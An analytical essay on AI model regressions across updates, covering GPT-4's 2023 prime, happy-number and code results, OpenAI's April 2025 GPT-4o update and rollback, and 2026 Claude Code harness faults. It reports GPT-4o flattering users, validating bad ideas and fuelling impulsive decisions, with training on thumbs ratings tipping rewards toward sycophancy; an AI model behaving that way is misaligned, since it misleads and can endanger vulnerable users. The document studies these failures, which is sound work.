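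Psychologists and linguists make a similar distinction between competence and performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who knows the material but fails from anxiety and one who passes by cheating. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4, it answered that 9677 was not prime, on the grounds that it equals 13 × 745, but correctly answered no when they asked separately whether 13 was a factor. Across their three sets of questions, GPT-4 identified 87% of its own false claims as false when shown them separately.

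People can use the distinction to excuse almost any poor result, because they can always say that the new version still has the capability and nobody has found the right prompt. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Whether a language model "tries" depends largely on the prompt. To claim that an update preserved a capability is therefore to predict that some reasonable change of prompt will restore the old performance, and researchers can test that prediction by looking for such a change.

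The happy-number results are harder for the critics to dismiss than the prime-number results. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1. Chen and colleagues asked how many happy numbers there were in each of 500 short intervals. The June version of GPT-4 answered "one" most of the time and scored 35.2%, so always guessing the same number would score roughly a third. The March version scored 83.6%, with answers averaging more than 2,000 characters. Guessing can't explain a score that high, so the March version could do this task when asked to reason.

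The critique came out before this task was in the paper and doesn't address it. In a talk on October 4, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) repeated that there was no evidence of lost capability, and added that slightly different prompts were needed to elicit it. That may well be true of the happy numbers. But the paper reports no prompt that got the June version back to 83.6%, so whether GPT-4 had lost the skill or still had it but no longer showed it remains open.

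### How much of the fall came from one instruction

The prompt for the prime questions told the model to "think step by step" before giving its answer. This is chain-of-thought prompting, which in 2023 was a standard way to get better answers to problems that take several steps. Chen and colleagues also ran the questions without that phrase, asking only for a yes or a no. GPT-4's accuracy in the four combinations was:

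| Prompt | March | June | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step, then answer | 84.0% | 51.1% | −32.9 |
| Answer only | 59.6% | about 51% | about −9 |

GPT-4's score fell 32.9 points with the instruction and about 9 without it, so about 24 points of the fall depended on how the new version responded to this particular instruction. Reading down the columns gives the same figure. The instruction added 24.4 points in March and none in June, because the new version mostly answered at once instead of following it.

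This is an interaction between model and context. The four-word phrase had been in the prompt all along and had helped the March version. Accuracy fell by about 33 percentage points in June mostly because of how the new model handled the phrase, but a developer who saw the drop would naturally have concluded that the model was bad at arithmetic.

The 9-point drop may understate the effect of everything else that changed, though. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on a balanced yes-or-no test. Without the instruction, GPT-4 started less than 10 points above that baseline and fell almost to it. It might have fallen further on a test with a lower baseline.

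The interaction was even larger on the happy numbers task. With the instruction, GPT-4's score fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, but without it the score rose slightly, from 27.0% to 32.0%. A researcher who had used only the short prompt would have reported a small improvement. Unlike GPT-4, GPT-3.5 benefited more from the instruction in June than in March on both tasks. In March it had tended to write "No" first and then reason to the opposite conclusion, and these responses were scored as wrong.

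Nobody outside OpenAI knows why GPT-4 stopped reasoning when asked to. Kapoor speculated to Scientific American that it tended to answer "composite" because the later training data might have contained fewer primes. A simpler possibility is that the June version had no new bias about numbers and just answered without reasoning first. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 that spring, before the June update, it usually answered in its first word and got most of the primes wrong, calling them composite. When they asked it to think step by step, it got at least 90% of them right. GPT-4 therefore already leaned toward "composite" when it answered quickly, and the June version would have scored much as it did if it answered quickly every time.

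### Changes of format that break software

The fall in working code, from 52% to 10%, had an even simpler cause. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 50 easy exercises from LeetCode, a programming practice site, and passed each answer straight to the site's automatic judge. The June version put a row of three backticks before and after the code. These marks make a chat window display code neatly, but they aren't valid Python. In the first version of the paper, they didn't check whether the code inside was correct. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that an attempt to be more helpful had counted against the model.

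For the final version, the researchers removed the extra text before checking the code, and GPT-4 passed 52% of the exercises in March and 70% in June. Fifty exercises are too few to be confident that its programming had improved, but the result doesn't support the idea that it had declined. The complaint that the June version followed instructions less closely still stands, because the prompt had asked for "the code only". A company that ran the output automatically, without removing the extra text, would have seen its success rate fall from about half to about a tenth.

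Formatting could also make a model appear to improve. One of the eight tasks used an agent built with LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to other software. The agent searched Wikipedia to answer questions that required combining several facts. It gave the exact answer 1.2% of the time with the March version of GPT-4 and 37.8% of the time with the June version. In the paper's example, the March version found the right answer but didn't format it as LangChain expected, so the agent returned an error message. OpenAI's extra training in structured output may have helped, although GPT-3.5 received the same kind of training and its score on this task fell by almost nine points.

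The best evidence that a prompt can undo this kind of damage comes from a different group's paper, *Evaluating Diverse Large Language Models for Automatic and General Bug Reproduction* (2023). It describes LIBRO, a tool that uses a language model to turn a written bug report into a test that triggers the bug. With the March version of GPT-3.5, LIBRO reproduced 164 of 750 known bugs. With the June version and the same prompt, it reproduced 72. The LIBRO team read the outputs and found that the June version was writing whole test files, while LIBRO expected single test methods. After they moved the examples into the system message and stressed that they wanted methods, the June version reproduced 168 bugs.

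This is the test that the capability argument requires, and here the capability was intact. However, the LIBRO comparison did not include the March model with the new prompt. If that prompt would also have raised the March score well above 164, the recovery could mask some real decline.

A very small change in output can cause this kind of failure. In another of the Stanford and Berkeley tests, the prompt asked for a yes or no in square brackets. GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, mainly because the June version began the word with a capital letter. If the kitchen firm's software paid a refund whenever it read "[yes]", the firm would have stopped paying refunds after the update, even though the assistant still made the same decisions.

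### What the comparison isolates, and what it leaves out

Chen and colleagues kept the prompts and settings the same, so the large differences they found must come from the snapshots, provided OpenAI kept its promise not to alter a pinned version. This is good evidence that the June training changed how GPT-4 responded to those prompts, but it doesn't show which part of the training was responsible. Zou's explanation to Fortune (2023) was that tuning a model for some tasks can have unintended effects on others.

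The fixed prompts also favor the older model. Kathy McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia, told Scientific American that people learn how to prompt a model and have to write their prompts differently when it changes. A comparison with unchanged prompts measures the drop in performance before anyone has adapted. This is the right measure for software that runs unattended, but a person using ChatGPT can rephrase a question after a poor answer.

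As in Usama and Qadir's experiments, average scores hid many changed answers. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. *Eureka* (2024) found the same pattern between two later versions of GPT-4. Gains and losses across a broad set of academic questions nearly canceled out, leaving an overall improvement of 0.4%. A deployer who asks a narrow range of questions may see mostly the gains or mostly the losses.

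The researchers queried the models through OpenAI's developer interface, not the ChatGPT app, and the two can behave differently. Nearly all their tasks were single questions with a checkable answer. By mid-July, people had been complaining for a couple of months, so some complaints predate June 27, when the aliases switched to the June snapshot. The snapshot can't have caused those complaints unless the app received it much earlier.

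In December, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) provided evidence closer to ordinary use. Visitors to the website type whatever they like, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The March version of GPT-4 had a rating of 1201 and the June version 1152, so the older version would win about 57% of direct contests. The two versions of GPT-3.5 were nearly level, at 1106 and 1112.

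LMSYS was cautious about the result because it had withdrawn the March GPT-4 from the site after the switch, so the two versions had mostly faced different opponents and perhaps different kinds of visitors. It put the March version back online to compare the two directly, and after 1,000 new votes the older model was still doing as well as before. These visitors weren't using ChatGPT either, but they chose their own questions and didn't know which version they were judging. They seem to have mildly preferred the March version.

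## What did the GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its rollback show?

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days and restored an earlier one. It had not reversed the change when it moved customers to a new version of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI then explained how it had trained, tested and released the GPT-4o update, so outsiders know much more about this episode than about most model changes. But nearly all of what they know comes from the company or from employees who talked to reporters.

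### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI says it began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. That day Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. The post appears in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Users started complaining right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

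By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt as a quick remedy. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. The episode therefore had four periods:

| Period | Model | System prompt | Behavior, according to OpenAI or its staff |
|---|---|---|---|
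| Before April 24 | Earlier version | Match the user's tone and "vibe" | Already too sycophantic |
| April 24 to 27 | April update | Match the user's tone and "vibe" | Noticeably more sycophantic |
| Late April 27 to 29 | April update | Be direct and avoid flattery | Much of the harm mitigated |
| After the rollback | Earlier version | Not stated | More balanced |

The wording of the prompts comes from *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025), which compares two copies that a well-known jailbreaker extracted from ChatGPT.

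### What each step can show

Complaints of extreme flattery began as the new version reached users, which is consistent with a change in the model. But many of these users knew about the update from Altman's post, and people who expect a difference are more likely to see one. The screenshots are better evidence than users' impressions because they record what ChatGPT wrote. But they are the most striking examples that a very large number of people could find, so they can't show how often the April version answered that way.

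The prompt patch is more interesting than a model swap alone because, for about a day, it gave users the same new weights with a different system prompt. OpenAI wrote that the patch mitigated much of the negative impact, though it gave no figure. If that is right, the behavior depended partly on the prompt.

A drop in flattery after the patch doesn't mean the old prompt caused the flattery. An instruction to avoid flattery will reduce it in almost any model that follows instructions, whatever the cause. The patch also made two changes at once, removing the line about matching the user's vibe and adding a warning against flattery. A better test would have been to remove the old line without adding anything.

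At first some OpenAI staff blamed the prompt. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, wrote on X that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had since found an antidote. Willison passed this on, then added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed the line about the user's vibe wasn't the cause, and that other observers said it had been in the prompt for much longer. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written three months later by four former US government technologists, quotes McLaughlin's remark in its account of the causes without the correction. A line that was already in the prompt can't explain a new problem by itself, but it could have contributed if the new model took it more literally, like the line about satisfied customers in the kitchen firm's prompt.

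The rollback is the best evidence that the model caused the sycophancy. OpenAI restored the old weights and reported that the behavior became more balanced, while ChatGPT's users and their reasons for using it can hardly have changed in a day. But the reversal may have been incomplete, because OpenAI didn't say whether it also restored the old system prompt. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, listed further changes to system prompts among the company's next steps. If the new prompt stayed, it accounts for some of the improvement after April 29.

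Sources also disagree about which version OpenAI restored. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, it was the dated snapshot from November 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was a version from late March, which staff called GG. The second account is more likely, because the reporters had spoken to employees and OpenAI itself wrote of returning to the "previous" version. The difference matters because restoring the November snapshot would have undone months of changes, while restoring GG undid only those made in April.

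### Nobody outside measured it

No one outside OpenAI seems to have systematically measured the April version while it was live. The outside evidence is a handful of single prompts. A Verge editor entered text from one of the alarming screenshots and got a more measured reply, according to a report that Techyes reproduced, but it is unclear whether this was before or after the prompt patch. After the rollback, a CNN reporter asked ChatGPT whether she was a god, and it answered that there was no evidence for it in any literal sense (CNN, 2025). Nobody had asked the April version the same question from the same account, so there is nothing to compare the answer with.

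A useful test would have needed little data. If the earlier version praised 20% of bad business plans and the April version praised 60%, then by the formula for comparing two rates, about 20 answers from each version would be enough to detect that difference four times out of five. The difficulty was getting a baseline, because someone needed to have collected answers in the ChatGPT app before April 24 and then repeated the test over a weekend.

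No one outside OpenAI can run the test now either. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI never issued a dated snapshot of the later versions of GPT-4o, and that the most recent fixed copy is from November 2024. Soon after the rollback, Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) whether the problem had really gone away and what sycophancy tests would have found, a question that only OpenAI can answer for the April version.

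### How training tipped toward flattery

OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to prompts, OpenAI scores them using a set of reward signals, and training makes the model more likely to write responses like those that scored well. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. The model's resulting behavior depends on which signals OpenAI uses and how much weight it gives each one.

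OpenAI believes the update's changes, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen even if nobody wants a flattering model. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan, and the model can reply honestly or with praise. The honest reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on the thumbs signal, while the praise scores 5 and 9. If the primary signal has 60% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, by 6.8 to 6.6. If its weight drops to 50%, the praise scores higher, by 7.0 to 6.5, so a modest change in the weights reverses the result. Because training repeats such comparisons over a huge number of responses, even a narrow lead can change the model a lot.

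People also give a thumbs-up moments after reading an answer, before they find out whether the advice was good. OpenAI's first explanation was that it had focused too much on this kind of short-term feedback.

It isn't clear how new it was for OpenAI to train on thumbs ratings. Willison was surprised that the company seemed to be using them in this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. But OpenAI's first statement describes the ratings as a regular part of how it shapes its models. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, traces the reliance on users' preferences back to before GPT-4o's release. ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on which ones they preferred. Staff called this LUPO, for "local user preference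 optimization". By this account, the April update went further in a direction the company had been taking for at least a year.

### Changes that the rollback can't separate

Besides the thumbs signal, the update included fresher training data, work on memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations), and other changes. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial by itself, but its early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem.

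The rollback removed all three changes together, so it can't show whether the thumbs signal did all the damage or the damage required all three. Three changes, each either present or absent, can make eight different models, but the public saw only the model with none of the changes and the model with all three.

OpenAI could separate the effects of the changes with an ablation, training versions that each leave out one change and measuring how much each version flatters. It tested the changes one at a time before launch, but those tests didn't measure sycophancy, so they couldn't have shown which changes made it worse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after the rollback, OpenAI's teams examined the update's components and traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This conclusion is more definite than the one in OpenAI's postmortem. The company may have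 had good internal evidence for it, but neither account includes ablation results.

Memory is particularly hard to assign to either the weights or the context. Training a model to use memory better changes its weights, but the memories ChatGPT stores about a user are part of the context, so restoring the old weights would not erase them. OpenAI wrote that memory had made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

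### Why the checks let it through

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before launch, and each had a gap where sycophancy was concerned.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, covered areas such as mathematics, coding and chat performance, and the results generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, but here the people at risk were ordinary users asking for advice. None of the tests used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's own rules for its models prohibited it. Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy test in 2022. But a test of whether a model gives in to a user's factual error could have missed the behavior OpenAI later described, in which the model fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

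The company also ran A/B tests, which gave a small number of users the new version and compared their responses with those of other users. This randomized design was better than the before-and-after comparison that outsiders had to rely on, but the tests measured the wrong things. They recorded thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Training had already pushed the model toward answers that do well on measures like these, so good results were weak evidence that the answers were good for people.

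Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, to choose the version, engineers made many candidates and narrowed them to a handful with the highest scores on intelligence and safety. Four employees told the reporters that in A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one candidate, which staff called HH, and returned to it more often from day to day.

Users' preferences also influenced the product through the choice among candidate models. Suppose ten candidates differ slightly in how much they flatter, and users tend to like flattery. A company that picks the users' favorite will tend to pick one of the more flattering candidates, even if it trained none of them on users' ratings. OpenAI both trained on users' ratings and used users' preferences to choose a model, so the two effects would have added up.

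The last check was a "vibe check", OpenAI's term for having experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it feels. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was off. The team found it too eager to keep a conversation going and over-the-top in how it validated users, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

The two accounts of this warning differ. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both accounts could be literally true if the discussion happened outside the formal testing. But if the employees are right, OpenAI had a fairly specific warning before the launch, which makes the missing test a weaker excuse.

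### A faulty model, a faulty context, or the wrong measures?

Adler took the first view. The day before the rollback, he told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had trained and deployed a model whose goals were so clearly different from those it wanted. *M-CARE* (2026), which writes up AI failures in the style of medical case reports, goes further, placing the fault in the model and finding none in the setting in which ChatGPT ran.

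The order of events supports the view that the model itself caused the problem. The flattery became extreme when the weights changed and eased when the old ones returned, while the suspect line in the prompt was reportedly older than the update. But *M-CARE* is too confident in ruling out the setting as a cause. It relies on OpenAI's public statements, and OpenAI reported that changing the prompt removed much of the problem and that memory sometimes made it worse. *M-CARE* also concludes that GPT-4o was not pathologically sycophantic before the update. That is hard to reconcile with Altman's April 27 statement that "the last couple of" updates had made the personality too sycophantic, which Live Science reported in *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025).

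People had also been bringing more personal matters to ChatGPT. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 825,000 exchanges from 300 people who donated their ChatGPT histories. It found that conversations about mental health had grown, as had people's treatment of ChatGPT as a companion. This helps explain why a flattering model could do harm, since a cheerful tone that is only silly in a reply about a cereal café could be dangerous for someone who has stopped taking their medication. But these habits had developed over months and years, so they can't explain why ChatGPT's answers changed over one weekend.

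Karnam and colleagues also found that the model had increasingly steered conversations. The share of conversations in which people followed at least one of its suggestions about where to take the conversation next rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the period of the data, and the behavior was more prominent after GPT-4o's release. Model Behavior's complaint that HH was too eager to keep talking may therefore describe an exaggerated form of an existing tendency.

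A third explanation is that OpenAI's measures of success favored agreeable models. This is compatible with the model being faulty, because it explains how the fault arose. If the fault came from the way OpenAI trained and chose its models, other versions should have had it too, perhaps in a milder form, whereas if it came only from the particular mix of changes in April, the versions before and after should have been fine.

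A good deal of evidence supports the second outcome. GG, the version from late March, was one of those Altman had called too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to it anyway because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Schechner and colleagues report that some staff had warned earlier that overusing signals from users could make the model unsafe. The same signals had produced what one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump in the number of people using ChatGPT each day. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had introduced systematic usage tracking in early 2023, and by April 2025 the rate at which people came back had become an important measure.

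OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Times that the company tracks return visits because they are a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. People do return to useful products, but they also return to flattering ones, so OpenAI can't distinguish usefulness from flattery by counting daily users.

The evidence that engagement measures caused the behavior is indirect. Sycophancy occurs in models across the industry, and training on human preferences can produce it even when no one measures engagement. The sources also don't show how much weight the return rate had in the decision to launch HH, compared with people's stated preferences between answers. OpenAI could learn more by scoring all the April candidates for sycophancy and checking whether users returned most to the most flattering ones.

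### The emails of March

The rollback could only remove what the April update had added, and some of the problems had started earlier. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe in their conversations. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails put the behavior "on our radar" as something new.

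HH can't have caused these emails. GG may have caused any that arrived at the very end of the month, but the Times gives no exact dates. If most came earlier, the problem began before GG, the version that OpenAI restored.

In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analyzed 137,154 posts from the largest ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, and about feeling attached to it, became steadily more common after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. They also built a monitoring method that compares each day's posts with earlier ones. It would have raised an alert about the therapy posts by October 29, 2024, six months before the rollback.

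The link to GPT-4o is less certain than that suggests. The researchers allowed a trend to change slope only on the dates of twelve major releases, so a rise that began in the spring of 2024 for some other reason could have been attributed to GPT-4o. They say they are not making a formal causal claim. Posts also reflect what people find worth posting about, which can change while the model stays the same. Still, the study is good evidence that emotional use of ChatGPT was growing long before April 2025.

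The April version, HH, was also live for only five or six days. By Wu's count, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, so HH accounted for a little over 1% of that time. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and described harmful conversations continuing through the spring and summer, when GG or a later version was running. Doctors and OpenAI disagree about how far the chatbot caused such crises. But if it did contribute, most of the exposure was to versions that OpenAI didn't withdraw in April.

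Users' own chat logs also support this. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) examined the chats of 19 people who had fallen into delusional thinking. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the conversations and GPT-5, which replaced it as the default in August 2025, for 11.8%. GPT-4o's share is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because it was the default for so long. The study had too little data to compare the two models, but it found sycophancy in both.

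Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected Reddit discussions from July to December 2025 and found that ChatGPT's flattery still annoyed or worried many users. One user recalled that the April release of GPT-4o had been objective and that the flattery started after May, which is almost the reverse of what OpenAI reported. People's memories can be a poor guide to how each version behaved, even when the update was well known.

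The rollback probably removed the most extreme flattery and left a milder form. Nobody can measure how much flattery it removed or left, because that would require sycophancy scores for HH, GG and the versions before them.

### What OpenAI promised

After the rollback, OpenAI committed to adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and treating problems of behavior or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B tests looked good. It also committed to giving more weight to hands-on testing, and it planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It promised to announce updates to ChatGPT's models, "subtle" or not, and explain their known limitations.

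The promise to announce updates is the easiest to check, and OpenAI has at least partly kept it. Its release notes now mention fairly small changes, such as the new response style that GPT-5.5 Instant got in May 2026. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that when OpenAI introduced that model earlier the same month, it published accuracy figures and let paying users keep the old model for three months. The two figures Axios gave were 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in difficult conversations. Both are improvements, so they offer less evidence that OpenAI is keeping its promise to explain limitations.

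A September 2025 routing change is a less clear case. On September 2, OpenAI announced that it would route some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. On September 27, according to Wu, Turley confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models in the middle of a conversation on sensitive or emotional topics. Although OpenAI had disclosed the practice in general terms, a user who had picked GPT-4o and noticed a sudden change of tone would still have had trouble working out why.

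Outsiders can hardly check OpenAI's promises about testing, because if the company stops a launch over a model's flattery, the public never sees that model. In July 2025, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. There have been some signs of progress since then. Experts who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o told the Times that GPT-5 was safer, and OpenAI says it adjusted its training so that user feedback would not count too much.

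The pressure that led to HH continued. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, according to Schechner and colleagues, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". For example, he wrote that OpenAI should top rankings like LM Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena.

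## What happens when the model stays the same and its surroundings change?

In the GPT-4 and GPT-4o episodes, OpenAI changed the weights while most of the setting stayed the same. Assistants from Anthropic and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, have also begun to behave differently, but the companies later reported that the model was the same and something around it had changed. If they are right, these episodes allow a comparison of the same model in different settings, which a model swap does not.

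### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code works through a programming task in many small steps, reading files, editing them and running commands, with some reasoning in between. In March 2026 users began to complain that it had become careless and forgetful. On April 23 Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

The company made the first change on purpose. On March 4, it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because on high the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Claude Code sends the effort level with each request, and a lower level makes the model faster but worse at hard problems. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster. A message in the program told users about the change, and most kept the new default. Anthropic restored the higher default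 on April 7.

The second change, which Anthropic released on March 26, contained a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so the model can see why it made its earlier edits. Anthropic's servers also keep a temporary copy of a recent conversation, called a cache, which makes the next request cheaper, and they discard it after a period of inactivity. The change was meant to make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour by having Claude Code delete the old reasoning once, when the cache was already gone. Instead, Claude Code kept deleting reasoning at every later turn of the session and saved only the latest block. The model had less and less record of why it was doing its work, and users saw it repeat itself, forget things and choose odd tools. Anthropic believes the deletions also kept the cache from working, which would explain why some users hit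 their usage limits early. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

The third change was the length limit in the system prompt, an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added it on April 16 and removed it on April 20, but doesn't explain how it made the code worse. The model may have been using some of that text to work out its next step, much as GPT-4 did better on prime numbers when it wrote out its reasoning.

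Putting the dates together gives five periods:

| Dates in 2026 | Faults active in Claude Code | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to 25 | Lower default effort | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| March 26 to April 6 | Lower default effort, deleted reasoning | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| April 7 to 9 | Deleted reasoning | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| April 10 to 15 | None | None |
| April 16 to 19 | Length limit | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

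A user who had manually set the effort to high would have noticed nothing until March 26, and after that only in sessions left idle for an hour. Another who kept the default but finished each session in one sitting would have seen worse results in March and a recovery on April 7. When thousands of such users post on the same forum, their reports look like one long decline that hits people at random, and many will conclude that the model has gotten worse.

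Anthropic had trouble seeing the pattern too. It began looking into the reports in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems. Many employees used a different build of Claude Code from the public one. Two unrelated experiments also made the caching bug harder to reproduce, one of them by suppressing it in most command-line sessions.

Developers use the API to send requests to the same models from their own software. Anthropic reports that it could confirm right away that the API and the layer that runs the models were unaffected, which narrowed the search. Damaged weights would have hurt API customers too, so the fault had to be in what Claude Code was sending. Anthropic didn't publish the comparison behind this, and API customers have different tasks and prompts, so outsiders have to take the conclusion largely on trust.

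The table also shows that none of the three faults was active from April 10 to 15. If Anthropic's list is complete, complaints about new sessions should have dropped in those six days, at least among people who had installed the update, but nobody seems to have checked.

### How an ablation found the bad line

Anthropic discovered the length limit's harm through ablation, removing lines from the system prompt to see what each one did. It ran a broader set of evaluations than it had before launch, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

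A drop of this size is easy to miss. Anthropic doesn't give the scores, but suppose the model solved 70% of the tasks without the line and 67% with it. A tester would need about 3,800 tasks for each version of the prompt to detect that difference four times out of five, by the formula for comparing two rates. Running both prompts on the same tasks reduces that number, but it is still large for a coding test. So it is not very surprising that the earlier tests found no regression in several weeks.

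A company that removes many lines and checks each removal on many evaluations will also find some 3% differences by chance. This one is more believable because it appeared with two models.

The second model also helps locate the fault. Anthropic had added the line with Opus 4.7 in mind, because that model writes at greater length than its predecessor. If the line had hurt only one of the two, the problem would have been a bad match between model and prompt. It hurt both about equally, which suggests the line itself was at fault, although two successive Claude models have a lot of training in common. But Anthropic wrote in its summary that the line did its damage "in combination with other prompt changes", and removing one line at a time can't fully describe a combination. If two lines are harmful only together, removing either one fixes the problem, so each looks like the sole cause. If either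 line is enough to cause the problem alone, removing just one changes nothing, so both look harmless.

A 3% drop is also much smaller than the decline some users described. According to Fortune (2026), a senior AI executive at AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Most such complaints date from before April 16, so they must have had another cause. The best outside evidence of that cause comes from AMD.

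### The audit of 6,852 session files

In early April Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker, filed a long complaint on Claude Code's GitHub page. *Thinking Depth Regression* (Agent Hypervisor, 2026) credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik, who posted the complaint's full text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Claude wrote the text from 6,852 session files that logged the team's work from January 30 to April 1. The analysis therefore covers the lower effort setting and the first week of the caching bug, but not the length limit.

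The logs record what the agent did, which makes them better evidence than memories of what it was like:

| Period | Files read per edit | Edits to files not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| March 8 to 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

From March 24 to April 1, the interruptions rose again, to 11.4. Most of those days fall after the caching bug appeared, and Anthropic's explanation can't have influenced the team because it didn't exist yet. The two accounts fit together well on this point. They also agree that Claude Code did worse work in March and that reduced reasoning was involved.

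The accounts differ on when the trouble started. Most of the fall in reading came in mid-February, weeks before the first change on Anthropic's list. Laurenzo and Vanik estimated the length of Claude's reasoning from a signature attached to each block of it, which tracks the length closely (a correlation of 0.97) and remains available when the reasoning is hidden. By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 late in the month. It was about 560 in the first days of March and 600 after March 12, so it hardly dropped around the time Anthropic lowered the default effort. Perhaps the team had chosen its own effort setting, or the signature became a poorer guide once Anthropic began hiding the reasoning.

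Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, answered the complaint and posted his answer on Hacker News as bcherny. The audit had linked the decline to the hiding of Claude's reasoning, which spread to all of the team's sessions between March 5 and 12. Cherny replied that this change affected only the display. The timing doesn't show whether he is right, because the lower default arrived the same week. He attributed the February drop to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason. Claude Code switched to it when Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 on February 9.

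If that is the explanation, the largest change in the audit doesn't belong among cases where the model stayed the same. The early February sessions probably ran on an older model, so the team got new weights and a new way of allotting reasoning at the same time. Adaptive thinking is hard to classify as part of the model or its surroundings anyway, because it is a setting under which the model determines how much to reason.

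Cherny later found more support for this explanation. He examined five transcripts from a user and found that every request had been sent at high effort, but the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up. He suggested turning adaptive thinking off, but the user tried this and reported similarly poor results. Anthropic's April 23 account doesn't list adaptive thinking among the causes. It also doesn't address a complaint, reported by InfoQ (2026), that Claude Code was handing more of its work to the cheaper model Haiku. In that case the harness would be swapping models, and a user might well experience the swap as the main model getting worse.

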